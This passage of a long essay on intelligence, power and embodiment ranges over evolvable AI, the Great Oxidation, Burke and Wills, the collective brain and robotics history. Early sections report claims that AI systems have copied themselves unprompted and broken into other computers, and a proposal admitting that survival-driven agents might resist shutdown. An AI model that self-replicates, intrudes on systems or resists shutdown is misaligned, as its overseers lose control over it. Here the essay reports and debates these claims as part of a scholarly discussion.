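Heylighen makes one large exception to his reassurance. If AI agents came to be selected for growing and reproducing on their own, and no longer for being useful, they could evolve values that conflict with human ones. Agents that needed electricity to copy themselves might compete with people for it. He compares such agents to computer viruses, but more dangerous because they would be intelligent and able to adapt. He advises against giving AI agents the power to replicate.

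His warning draws on work by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry on what they call *evolvable AI*. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) summarise its ingredients as replication, heredity, variation and selection. In a "breeder" setting, people decide which versions get copied, whereas in an open "ecosystem" whatever copies itself best becomes common. Rana and Singh want regulators to have a measurable threshold for when a system is evolvable enough to need special controls. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute involved in the original work, such systems could pass on what they had learned and improve themselves by design, without waiting for useful random mutations as organisms do.

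The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thinks people have exaggerated how close it is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that AI systems have already copied themselves without anyone telling them to, and have broken into other computers to do so. They accept that this is not yet evolution by natural selection. But such copying means that Heylighen's reassurance depends on people keeping control over which systems get copied, which a theory of values can't guarantee.

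### Giving machines something to lose

Heylighen finds safety in machines having nothing at stake, but *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* proposes to give them something to lose. When a simulated agent "dies" in ordinary training, the program usually resets it. Under the 2025 proposal, some states would be final from the agent's point of view. Damage could blunt its sensors, weaken its limbs or disrupt its decision-making, and the agent would have to keep itself in working order. This is meant to teach it to be careful about actions it can't undo, such as smashing a jar rather than taking off the lid.

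The proposal also predicts that vulnerable agents would learn to care for one another, because each would depend on the others to stay alive. The evidence so far only partly supports this. In one experiment the proposal cites, two simulated agents both had to keep their internal states in balance to survive. An agent helped its partner only when the researchers made the partner's condition part of what drove the agent's own behaviour. Being vulnerable and able to observe the partner's condition was not enough.

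*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* admits that an agent that wants to go on existing might resist being switched off, but argues that agents able to reshape the world with no stake in it may be even more dangerous. Bruiger thinks the problem has no clean solution. A tool reflects its maker's values, but a truly autonomous system would have its own, which its makers could influence only about as much as parents influence their children's.

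According to the proposal, an agent that must survive for a long time in an unpredictable place does well to maximise its *empowerment*, roughly the range of future states that its actions can bring about. Opposable thumbs, for instance, increased humans' empowerment by letting them handle many more kinds of object. A creature that depends on its surroundings therefore has a reason to gain control over them, whereas the limit claim treats dependence as a restraint on what a mind does to the world.

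### How bacteria changed the air

For its first two billion years, the Earth had almost no free oxygen in its air. Some early bacteria lived by photosynthesis, but they took the hydrogen they needed from substances such as hydrogen sulphide. The ancestors of today's *cyanobacteria* evolved a way to get it from water, which was far more plentiful. In simplified form, the reaction is

CO₂ + H₂O + light → CH₂O + O₂

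Here CH₂O stands for the sugars and other organic matter that the cell keeps, and oxygen is the waste. If the cell later rots in the presence of oxygen, the reaction runs in reverse and uses up as much oxygen as it released. Oxygen can therefore build up only if some of the organic matter is buried before it rots and other chemicals do not consume the oxygen first.

*The Archean origin of oxygenic photosynthesis and extant cyanobacterial lineages* compares the genes of living cyanobacteria and dates oxygen-producing photosynthesis to at least 360 million years before the Great Oxidation, when oxygen became a lasting part of the air. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* reports signs that oxygen appeared briefly as early as 2.9 billion years ago, though *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event* casts doubt on such early traces. Wang and Li (2026), in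 *Stagewise oxygenation of the Earth’s atmosphere and oceans*, describe an early ocean with oxygen only in "oases", sunlit patches near the coast. Dissolved iron, volcanic gases and other chemicals used up the oxygen before it could spread. Around 2.4 billion years ago, the oases began to produce oxygen faster than these chemicals could remove it.

The evidence that oxygen rose is strong because it comes from several kinds of rock. In air without oxygen, sunlight drives reactions that leave an unusual mixture of sulphur isotopes (atoms of different weights) in sediments. This mixture disappears from the record once oxygen passes about a millionth of its present level. *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics* lists further signs, including the first red, rusty sediments on land and the disappearance of uranium minerals, which oxygen destroys, from river sands.

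The rise was neither quick nor steady. Alcott, Mills and colleagues (2026), in *A nutrient control on oxygenation dynamics during Earth’s Great Oxidation Episode*, date it from about 2.43 to 2.06 billion years ago, with large swings along the way. Wang and Li's estimates for the whole history are these:

| Billions of years ago | Oxygen in the air, compared with today |
|---|---|
| Before 2.4 | Less than a millionth |
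| 2.4 to 2.1 | Perhaps a thousandth to a tenth |
| 2.0 to 1.4 | About 0.1% to 1% |
| 1.4 to 1.0 | Rising above 1% |
| 0.8 to 0.5 | Possibly above 30% at times, with large swings |
| Since 0.41 | Close to today's level |

The figures in the middle of the table are uncertain. *Marine phosphorus and atmospheric oxygen were coupled during the Great Oxidation Event* allows for a peak anywhere from 1% to 40% of today's oxygen level, followed by a collapse. But on any of these estimates, oxygen took about two billion years from the start of the Great Oxidation to settle near its present level.

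### Ice ages and mass death

The Great Oxidation coincided with severe ice ages, in some of which ice came close to the Equator. Oxygen may have helped to cause them. The young Sun was fainter than today's, and methane, a strong greenhouse gas produced by other microbes, may have helped keep the planet warm. *What the Solar System Can Teach Us About Rocky Exoplanets* says that methane breaks down faster in air that contains more oxygen. *Atmospheric oxygen and methane on the early Earth* notes that oxygen was also rising during a second group of global ice ages, between 800 and 600 million years ago, and infers that life may have tended to destabilise the climate. If oxygen helped to cause the earlier ice ages, it must have risen before them, and *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* reports that recent work favours this order. But *Redox Dynamics of the Atmosphere and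 Oceans*, which counts at least three global glaciations in that earlier period, describes the causal connection as obscure.

Ice also affected oxygen. Alcott and colleagues studied rock drilled in South Africa that formed on the sea floor around the last of these ice ages. They argue that melting ice led to a rush of phosphorus from the land into the sea. This nutrient limits how much can grow there, so cyanobacteria flourished and oxygen rose. The oxygen then reacted with minerals on land, which sent sulphate into the sea. Microbes turned the sulphate into hydrogen sulphide, which released more phosphorus from iron minerals in the mud. Eventually the sulphate ran low, the iron trapped the phosphorus again and oxygen fell. The cyanobacteria had set off changes that first helped them grow and then held them back.

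Many accounts add that oxygen killed most of the life then on Earth. Oxygen damages unprotected cells and is poisonous to many microbes that evolved without it. *The strange history of atmospheric oxygen* calls the resulting extinction one of the most disastrous biological events in Earth's history. But it also says that oxygen rose sharply to roughly today's level about two billion years ago, which conflicts with Wang and Li's much lower figures. Algeo and Shen (2023), in *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation*, consider mass death a reasonable inference from oxygen's toxicity, but say that direct evidence of a mass extinction among microbes "remains scant". Microbes seldom leave fossils that reveal their species, so nobody can count the species that disappeared.

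*Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* found a far greater variety of microbes in the oxygen-free part of a modern site resembling the early Earth than in the water exposed to oxygen. This fits the idea that oxygen wiped out many ancient lineages, but the evidence is indirect because the study compared two present-day habitats rather than the world before and after oxygen built up. The slowness of that change also counts against a sudden catastrophe. According to Wang and Li, the deep ocean remained without oxygen until about 400 million years ago, so microbes that could not tolerate the gas had somewhere to live for most of that time. Their descendants still live in mud and in animals' guts. Oxygen probably killed a great many microbes in surface waters, but the evidence does not show that it killed most of life.

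### Niche construction

Biologists call it *niche construction* when organisms change their surroundings in ways that alter the conditions they and others live under. The idea owes much to the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who in 1983 put the usual view of evolution in the form of two equations:

dO/dt = f(O, E)  
dE/dt = g(E)

O is the state of the organisms, E is the state of the environment, and d/dt means the rate of change. Organisms change in response to their environment, but the environment changes only for reasons of its own, as when a continent drifts or a volcano erupts. Lewontin replaced the second equation with

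dE/dt = g(O, E)

so that each side now affects the other. Cyanobacteria changed the air, for instance, and the new air then favoured organisms that could withstand oxygen or use it to get more energy from food.

John Odling-Smee, who coined the term "niche construction", developed the idea with Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman in a 2003 book. They argued that it is an evolutionary process in its own right, alongside natural selection. A young beaver inherits its parents' genes, but it may also inherit a dam and a pond, which they called an *ecological* inheritance. The pond affects which genes will serve the beaver well.

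Critics accept the facts but doubt that they call for a new theory. Darwin's last book was about how earthworms change the soil, and biologists have studied such effects ever since. The critics add that natural selection is still needed to explain why beavers build dams. Richard Dawkins objected that the term "niche construction" covers two different things. A dam benefits the beavers that build it, so selection can favour better builders. Other changes are by-products of what organisms do, and Dawkins wanted to call these "niche changing". By his test the Great Oxidation was mostly a by-product, since cyanobacteria did not release oxygen in order to change the air.

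Cyanobacteria complicate the argument that links power to need. They have needs, but they did not need oxygen in the atmosphere. It was waste from an activity that served a different purpose, yet it was the largest change that living things had yet made to the planet. The oxygen may even have been bad for them. *Early‐Branching Cyanobacteria Grow Faster and Upregulate Superoxide Dismutase Activity* found that some living cyanobacteria from the oldest branches of the family grow faster in a simulated early atmosphere without oxygen.

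Cyanobacteria also show that an organism can depend on its environment and still change it greatly. They could not live without water, light and phosphorus, yet they transformed the air and the chemistry of the sea, and perhaps the climate. A defender of the limit claim could fairly reply that this took vast numbers of organisms and hundreds of millions of years, and that none of them was intelligent. That is true, but it also weakens the opposing view, because it shows that a great effect on the Earth need not be a sign of great intelligence. Cyanobacteria had this effect by multiplying. Their growth depended on how much phosphorus reached the sea, and they could not go looking for more. Humans have eased the same limit on their farmland by mining phosphate rock and spreading it as fertiliser.

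## The Burke and Wills expedition and human dominance of the Earth

Mining phosphate takes people who know where the rock is, people who can build the machinery, and farmers who will buy the product. Nobody could do all of it alone. Human dominance of the Earth may therefore come from the work of a great many people over many generations, rather than from the intelligence of the individual brain. Three explorers in the Australian desert in 1861 provide one test of this, because they were clever but had lost their supplies and knew little of what the local people knew.

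### Starving at Cooper Creek

The Victorian Exploring Expedition left Melbourne in August 1860 to cross Australia from south to north. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills*, it was one of the most expensive expeditions in Australian history, and its baggage included an oak table and 50 gallons of rum for reviving tired camels. Its leader, Robert O'Hara Burke, had no experience of exploring. In December he set out from a depot at Cooper Creek, a string of waterholes in the desert, with the surveyor William John Wills and two other men, John King and Charles Gray. They got close to the north coast in February, but Gray died on the way back. The other three reached the depot on 21 April 1861, about nine hours after the men waiting there had left. They dug up the food left for them and tried to walk to a settlement in South Australia, but they lost their last two camels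 and had to turn back for lack of water.

The Yandruwandha people lived along the creek. Wills recorded in his journal that on 7 May some of them gave him and Burke fish and a bread they called nardoo until the two men could eat no more. The explorers wanted to make the bread themselves but didn't know what it came from. Three days later Wills went looking for nardoo and could not find "a single tree of it". Nardoo is a small fern with leaves like clover that springs up on mud flats after rain. The edible part is a hard spore case a few millimetres across, which lies on the dry mud after the plant has died. King spotted some on 17 May, and Wills wrote that they could now support themselves even if they had to stay on the creek until help came.

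They gathered nardoo, pounded it with a stone from an empty shelter and grew steadily weaker. By 20 June they were living on nardoo alone, eating four or five pounds of it a day between them. Wills noted that it satisfied his appetite but seemed to give no nourishment. At the end of the month Burke and King left him with food and water and went to find the Yandruwandha, which all three thought was their only chance. Burke died within a few days, and King returned to find Wills dead too.

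A few weeks earlier, the Yandruwandha had been bringing fish to the explorers' camp. *John King's Narrative*, which King gave to his rescuers that September, describes how Burke stopped this. After one man ran off with an oilcloth, a large group came back at night with cooked fish. Burke knocked the nets out of their hands and told King to fire, because he feared that if he became too friendly they would always be at the camp.

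Once he was alone, King followed footprints to a Yandruwandha camp, where the people fed him. They hinted more than once that he should leave, but he kept following them. He shot crows for them and tended a woman's sore arm, and she and her husband then gave him nardoo every morning and night. In time they treated him as one of themselves. When he showed them Burke's body, they wept and covered it with bushes. On 15 September, a relief party led by Alfred Howitt found King still living with them.

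### What historians dispute

The usual explanation of the deaths is that the explorers copied only part of the recipe for nardoo. The plant contains thiaminase, an enzyme that deprives the body of thiamine (vitamin B1). A severe lack of thiamine causes beriberi, which weakens the legs and can kill. The anthropologist Philip Clarke, in a chapter reprinted in the Milparinka Heritage and Tourism Association's *The Yarli Project 2* (2023), says that nardoo has to be pounded, sluiced with water and baked before it is fit to eat. The medical review *Wernicke's encephalopathy* notes that heat destroys most thiaminases but that the one in nardoo can withstand high temperatures, and mentions a suggestion that the men did not soak it for long enough.

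It isn't certain which step in preparing nardoo protected the Yandruwandha. The National Museum of Australia says that the explorers ate the plant raw, but King described boiling it and Wills had it as porridge. The Yandruwandha did not always cook it either. On 3 June they served Wills a bowl of raw nardoo flour mixed with water to a thin paste, which they seemed to consider a delicacy. An observer in 1894, whom Clarke quotes, watched people in south-west Queensland pound the cases, knead the flour with water and bake the dough in ashes, but did not mention any washing. The Yandruwandha also ate their nardoo with a lot of fish, which the explorers mostly lacked by the end.

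Phoenix (2017), who walked the whole route for his doctoral thesis, *More like a picnic party*, denies that nardoo "poisoned" the men. They had been underfed for months, and Wills complained of the cold and of having no fat or sugar. But King's later health suggests a lack of thiamine. He had lasting nerve damage and died in 1872, aged 33. Starvation and vitamin deficiency probably both contributed to the deaths, but nobody can now determine how much each mattered.

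Burke's conduct is also disputed. Clarke thinks all the men would have had a much better chance with an experienced Aboriginal guide. One such guide, known as Dick, had already saved two lost members of the expedition by taking them to local people, and the two men then lived for weeks on nardoo flour. State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides* reports that Burke regarded Aboriginal people as "inferior". Phoenix replies that the expedition did employ guides, and that Burke went north without them because camels made finding water less urgent. He thinks ordinary customs on both sides explain the trouble at the creek.

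In 1875 a newspaper reported a claim, which it attributed to an old Aboriginal woman, that King shot Burke. The historian Darrell Lewis has defended the claim, but Phoenix rejects it because it relies on one anonymous and unverified source. When the traveller Francis Birtles interviewed old people in the area in 1915, one who had shared a hut with King remembered him as a "good feller".

### The collective brain

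However these disputes turn out, three capable adults could not keep themselves alive in a place where families had lived for generations. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses their story in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) to argue that humans owe their success less to individual cleverness than to what he calls the *collective brain*. People copy those around them, especially the ones who seem to do well. Now and then someone makes a lucky mistake or a small improvement, and others copy that too. After many generations, a group has skills that none of its members could have invented. The psychologist Michael Tomasello calls this process cumulative cultural evolution and, according to *The SocialAI school*, credits it with humanity's most impressive achievements.

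Henrich's clearest example is manioc, a root that contains cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, and leave part of it to stand for days before baking it. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but slow poisoning might still set in years later. Someone who reasoned from experience would probably drop the tedious steps and notice nothing wrong. The harm from nardoo was also hard to notice, because it filled the explorers' stomachs while their health declined over several weeks.

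The Yandruwandha also had to know when to use such a food. Clarke describes how people in the region spread out into the desert after rain and moved back to the waterholes in droughts, when nardoo might be most of the food left. They kept heavy grindstones at their main camps, stored surplus food in shelters and used songs about the country's creation to pass on what they knew about it. The neighbouring Diyari had a word, *pita-ru*, meaning "always pounding", for the lament of women in a drought.

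Experiments have tested Henrich's theory with controls that were missing in the case of the three sick and hungry men. In 2014 Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues had students learn to copy a picture with unfamiliar image-editing software. Each student passed on advice and finished work to the next "generation". Some students could learn from one predecessor and others from five. After ten generations, the least skilled student in the groups with five teachers did better than the most skilled in those with one.

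Evidence from real societies is more mixed. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that Pacific islands with larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. Mark Collard and others have found no such relationship among hunter-gatherers elsewhere, whose toolkits seemed to depend more on how risky their environment was. Skills are well known to accumulate across generations, but researchers haven't established how much this depends on the size of the group.

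### Toddlers and apes

If culture does so much, what do individual brains contribute? In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a tool that would work. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or learning to open a tube by watching a person do it.

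| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tests, correct answers | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tests, correct answers | 74% | about a third | about a third |

If humans just had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of test. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Herrmann and colleagues took the results as evidence against that idea. They proposed that humans have a special talent for learning from other people, and that this talent gives a child access to everything else.

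The comparison has weaknesses. Humans ran the tests, which may have favoured the children on social tasks. The chimpanzees were about ten years old on average, so the study compared toddlers with much older animals. *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* mentions other studies in which children did better than chimpanzees on physical problems.

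Social learning and individual problem-solving may not be separate abilities either. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran and Bornean orangutans living in similar conditions in zoos. The Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, were better at solving problems, as we would expect if evolving to learn from others also makes animals better at working things out alone.

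Individual brains matter a great deal, though perhaps mainly because they let people join a culture. A human child brought up almost anywhere can learn whatever the adults there know, whereas a chimpanzee can live among people for decades without learning to farm or write.

### How much people have changed

The things people have made with all this learning now weigh about as much as all living things, not counting the water in them. Emily Elhacham, Ron Milo and colleagues estimated in 2020 that everything people had made and were still using, mostly concrete, gravel, bricks and asphalt, weighed about 1.1 trillion tonnes. In 1900 the human-made total was only about 3% of the living one. The date when it overtakes the living total is uncertain by about six years either way, and counting the water in living things would delay it until the 2030s. Weight is also a crude measure of power, since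 a tonne of gravel under a road counts the same as a tonne of rainforest.

Figures for mammals come closer to showing who controls the land. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Milo estimated that humans made up 36% of the world's mammals by weight, livestock 60% and wild mammals 4%. In 2023 Lior Greenspoon and colleagues used data on many more species to revise the estimate to about 390 million tonnes of humans, 630 million of domesticated mammals and 60 million of wild ones, which raises the wild share to nearly 6%. Marine mammals account for two-thirds of that wild weight, and without them the wild share is about 2%. In 2025 Greenspoon and colleagues estimated that in 1850 wild mammals weighed about as much as humans and their domestic animals combined.

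### The war on the emus

Maciej Cegłowski, a software developer, doubts that intelligence gives this kind of control. In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, he imagines the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get an unwilling cat into a carrier, and argues that Hawking's intelligence would not help. He adds that groups of people with modern technology can fail in the same way. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns set out to kill the emus that were damaging farmers' crops, but the birds scattered, and Cegłowski concludes that the emus won.

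The soldiers failed, but they used only some of the means humans had. In late 1932 Major G. P. W. Meredith took a few men, two machine guns and 10,000 rounds to the wheat country of Western Australia, where there were about 20,000 emus. By the end he claimed 986 kills, at ten rounds each. The government then offered bounties, and local hunters claimed more than 57,000 of them in six months of 1934. Fences later kept most emus out of the farmland. Emus are still common elsewhere in Australia, but the area where the soldiers failed now grows wheat. On King Island, Kangaroo Island and Tasmania, emus died out without a military campaign, within decades of European sealers and settlers arriving.

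Rabbits would have supported Cegłowski's case better. A settler released some in Victoria in 1859, and Australians have since failed to get rid of them with fences, poison and two deliberately spread viruses. People can transform a continent and still be unable to undo one of their mistakes. But a species can survive human attempts to kill it without stopping humans from taking most of the land.

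The relief parties that searched for Burke and Wills found good grazing country around Cooper Creek, and by the 1870s settlers were running cattle there. The Yandruwandha understood the place far better than the settlers did, but knowing how to survive in the desert did not give them the power to keep control of it. The settlers were no more intelligent, but they had firearms, livestock and a much larger population behind them.

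### Intelligence, technology and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the debate about superintelligence should focus on power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than on intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but can alter the climate because they have better knowledge and tools. In that sense, they say, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology.

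They also hold that an AI system's power over the world depends on the tools, money and permissions that people give it, so people can limit that power even as the system's abilities grow. Similarly, King was the same man in September as in July, but in July he was starving alone and by September he belonged to a community that could feed him.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, asks how people came to have technology, if not through intelligence. The collective brain is part of the answer, since people developed nardoo bread without understanding vitamins. But trial and error alone would not have produced the transistor, and even copying takes a brain that can copy. The growth in human power since 1900 is also weak evidence about what intelligence can do. Human brains have hardly changed in that time, so better brains can't explain the growth, but nor can the growth show what would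 happen if something with much better brains came along.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the most powerful people are seldom the cleverest, but points out that they hire clever people. On this view, intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient, because a person also needs goals and courage. The paper expects machines to get their goals from users, to need no courage, and to be able to hire both people and other machines.

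Another dispute is over what to compare. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people working with its help. The reply objects that this is true almost by definition, since every improvement in the machine also counts as an improvement in the team. Chess illustrates the problem with this comparison. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person and a computer together would beat a computer alone. According to the reply, by about 2013 the person no longer contributed anything to the team.

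Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess, where the human weakness is speed of calculation. But in his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan states their thesis as "most tasks aren't like chess". They argue that people already do many tasks nearly as well as the randomness of the world allows, so they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events. *AI is Not Normal Technology* answers that the limit may apply only to humans. Researchers predicting protein shapes were stuck at about 40% accuracy until the program AlphaFold reached about 90%, and a lack of speed was not what had held them back.

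In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson reported a statistical tie in forecasting between a team of ten professionals and the ten best AI systems, which had been far behind a year earlier.

The collective brain is less reassuring about machines than it may seem, because AI systems need not work alone. A single superintelligent program with no tools or allies might do little, as a lone genius might. But *AI is Not Normal Technology* asks readers to imagine a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann working together at machine speed. Such a group could have the advantages that Henrich describes, with many minds and quick copying of whatever works. It would also start from much of what humanity has written down, and François Chollet thinks that most human intelligence is stored in civilisation. It might still lack knowledge that people pass on mainly by speech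 and example, such as how to make nardoo safe to eat.

### In what sense humans overwhelm the Earth

Humans clearly overwhelm their environment in the sense of transforming it. They also dominate other large animals, most of which now live only where people allow and in the numbers people allow, but they do not dominate rabbits or microbes. Humans have done all this while depending on air, water and crops as much as ever.

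In the remaining sense, humans have partly destroyed the conditions of their own life. They have raised the amount of carbon dioxide in the air by about half since before the Industrial Revolution, and the resulting warming threatens harvests and coastal cities. Yet there are more than eight billion people, and on average they live far longer than their ancestors did. The damage is clearer in particular places. Wheat farmers in Western Australia cleared deep-rooted native plants that had kept the water table low. The water then rose and brought salt up with it, and the state's agriculture department estimates that more than a million hectares of farmland are badly affected. Much of that land is in the region where farmers had displaced emus.

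## Shakey, Brooks's insect-like robots and the robots of 2026

Farmers needed hands as well as brains to clear the wheat country. Machines have long been much better at calculating than at handling things. Supporters of embodied cognition think this is because engineers tried to build the reasoning first and add a body later, whereas in nature thinking grew out of sensing and moving. Robot builders have been trying both approaches for decades.

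### Shakey's prepared rooms

From 1966 to 1972, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California worked on a robot nicknamed Shakey. It was a rack of electronics on wheels, with a television camera and range-finder in a movable head and "cat-whisker" switches that detected bumps. It had no arm, so it could move things only by pushing them. A radio link connected it to a large computer, which did the reasoning.

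*Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the project's technical reports. Shakey's software kept a model of the building and updated it using pictures from the camera. In one set of experiments, the model began with 170 statements in formal logic, which gave the position of each box, the rooms that each door joined and whether the door was clear. A planning program called STRIPS worked only on this model. For each action, it had three lists of statements, covering what must be true beforehand, what stops being true afterwards and what becomes true. To go through a door, Shakey had to be next to it and the door had to be clear. Afterwards the program deleted the statement that Shakey was in the first room and added one that it was in the second. STRIPS began with the goal, found an action that would achieve it, and then looked for earlier actions that would make that one possible.

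In one demonstration, the researchers typed an order for Shakey to block a doorway with a particular box. STRIPS planned a route through a room whose contents were listed as unknown in Shakey's model. The researchers then put an extra box in front of that room's far door. Shakey photographed the extra box, and the software measured it, named it BOX3 and added it to the model. A supervising program then found another route with the same pattern of steps, which took Shakey through the doorway it was about to block.

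SRI had made the rooms easy for Shakey to see. The team painted the boxes and wedges plain red, grey or white. Black would have given sharper edges but reflected too little light for the range-finder. Red looked dark to the camera and still reflected enough. The floor tiles had no visible markings, and the lighting left almost no shadows. Dark skirting boards showed where the walls began. The robot also used these boards to correct its estimate of its own position, which drifted as it rolled (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, *Shakey*, 2017).

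Even so, Shakey was very slow. Moravec (1998), in *Shakey the robot*, wrote that on "a very good day" it could make and carry out a plan over a period of hours. Edward Feigenbaum, a contributor to the 2017 article, guessed that it never covered a kilometre in total. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), pointed out that Shakey and similar robots spent most of their computing time perceiving their surroundings and building the model, and relatively little on planning. A much cleverer planner would therefore have saved little time.

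### Dreyfus on rules and relevance

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that no amount of work would extend this method to ordinary surroundings. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalls that Marvin Minsky, the head of MIT's AI laboratory, expected a few million stored facts to give a computer common sense. Dreyfus replied that the hard part was knowing which facts mattered in a given situation. One version of this difficulty is the *frame problem*, in which a program has to work out which of its stored facts are still true after something in the world changes. STRIPS treated everything not on an action's lists as unchanged. That was safe in a building where almost nothing moved unless Shakey pushed it, but it would not be in a family kitchen.

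Adding more rules does not obviously help. *Dreyfus Class Presentation* (1998) gives the example of judging a jockey's chances in a race. The jockey's record matters, but goldenrod growing beside the track matters only if the jockey is allergic to it. A programmer could add a rule about allergies, but the program would then need another rule for when to apply that one, and so on without end. Minsky suggested storing descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, with the facts that usually matter in each. Dreyfus objected that the program would need a further description to recognise that it was at a birthday party.

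Dreyfus drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty for a different account of skill. People who are good at hammering or finding their way around a city act without looking up rules. Practice has changed how they see the situation, so that a familiar street corner looks like the place to turn. Dreyfus called this *skilful coping* and thought that reasoning depended on it.

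This is a strong objection to programs that people write rule by rule, but a weaker one to a machine that learns from examples which features matter, as people presumably do. Dreyfus himself had hopes for one theory of how the brain learns. His argument therefore rules out only one way of building a skilful machine.

### Brooks's layers

Brooks, then at MIT, came to a similar view by building robots. He argued that most of what people do every day is routine activity in a changing world and not problem-solving, and that a complete inner model is both impossible to obtain and unnecessary. His first robot of this kind, Allen, sensed its surroundings with sonar, by timing the echoes of pulses of sound. Brooks gave it three layers of control:

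1. *Avoid.* Each echo counted as a push away from whatever had caused it. The push weakened with the square of the distance, so an obstacle one metre away pushed four times as hard as one two metres away. With only this layer running, Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, and then scurried off without hitting anything.
2. *Wander.* About every ten seconds, this layer picked a random direction. The system combined it with the pushes from the first layer, so Allen roamed about but still swerved round obstacles.
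3. *Explore.* This layer used the sonar to find a distant place and headed for it, overriding the random direction. The first layer could still push Allen off course, so the third used the turning of the wheels to measure where the robot had really gone, and corrected the heading.

All the layers ran at once, and the lower ones kept working if a higher one failed. Allen had no map of the building to update. Like the fielder who follows Chapman's rule, it kept sensing and correcting instead of making a forecast.

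Brooks summed up the idea as "The world is its own best model", in a passage that A History of AI quotes. He added that the world is always up to date and contains every detail. BOX3 was unexpected only because the model in Shakey's software was out of date, and Allen would have steered round it. In 1988, when NASA held a workshop on exploring other planets, Brooks proposed sending swarms of cheap robots instead of one large rover. To show that this could work, he had two people build Genghis, a walking robot that weighed less than a kilogram, in twelve weeks with motors from model aeroplanes.

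### Tasks that need concepts

Brooks hoped to work up from insects to people by adding layers. David Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, accepted that a creature can do a surprising amount without concepts, by which he meant the ability to recognise what different things have in common and think about it when they are absent. A jigsaw puzzle, for example, can be solved mostly by looking. Each piece either fits or doesn't, and placing one correctly never spoils a later move, so the player needn't think ahead.

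But Kirsh thought that much of life was unlike a jigsaw. He listed five kinds of activity in which the immediate surroundings do not settle what to do:

- predicting what other people or animals will do
- preparing for things beyond the range of the senses
- using advice or a recipe written from someone else's point of view
- solving problems, such as how to make room in a refrigerator for a new pot
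- creative activity, such as conversation or music.

Making tea for guests combines several of these. Simple control may be enough to pour and stir once everything is laid out. But the tea-maker first has to know how many people are coming, check that there are enough cups and biscuits, and stack the tray so that nothing falls on the way to the parlour. The tea-maker has to make these decisions without the relevant information in view.

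Later work mostly supports Kirsh. Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory that collected drinks cans, was more capable than later robots of the same type, but there is no record that it ever did the whole job without a fault. Other engineers found that higher layers interfered with lower ones, so a small change near the bottom could mean redesigning everything. In 1992 Brooks's group began to build Cog, a robot with a roughly human upper body. Dreyfus reports that it achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. He considered Brooks's earlier robots an important advance, but thought they resembled ants, because they responded to a few fixed features and could not notice that something new had become important. Simple behaviours did succeed commercially in the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner from a company that Brooks co-founded, which could do its job without anticipating events such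 as a guest's visit.

### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec built robots at Stanford, including a cart that lost track of its position when shadows moved with the sun. In the 1980s he and others noticed that computers could do things people find hard, such as playing draughts well, but not things a one-year-old does easily, such as recognising objects and moving among them. This became known as *Moravec's paradox*.

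Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to make animals extremely good at seeing and moving, while abstract reasoning is recent and people still do it badly. An activity can therefore feel easy because the brain is well adapted to it.

Epoch AI's *Moravec’s paradox and its implications* finds this incomplete, because basic communication is also ancient, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. It suggests that a skill will be hard to reproduce if it is old and has made a large difference to survival. It adds that people underestimate such skills, like walking across a cluttered room, because almost everyone has them to a similar degree.

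Human genes cannot encode these skills directly, because they hold far too little information to specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. According to Epoch AI, evolution must have produced a body and a brain that learn the skills quickly. If so, engineers have to find a good way for machines to learn, which is difficult, but the paradox gives no reason to think that machines can never acquire the skills. Epoch AI used the paradox to predict that machines would take over mathematics and software before plumbing, car repair and surgery.

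### How robots learn in 2026

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three levels of control now usual in humanoid robots. A vision-language model, trained on pictures and text, uses images of the scene to work out what an instruction requires. A second model turns this into movement commands. A fast controller then coordinates the joints and keeps the robot balanced. In 1991 Brooks had dismissed attempts to put a reasoning system on top of a reactive one, saying that they only postponed the reasoning system's problems. Yet this arrangement puts something like Shakey's planner on top of something like Allen's quick reactions, though learning has replaced most of the handwritten rules.

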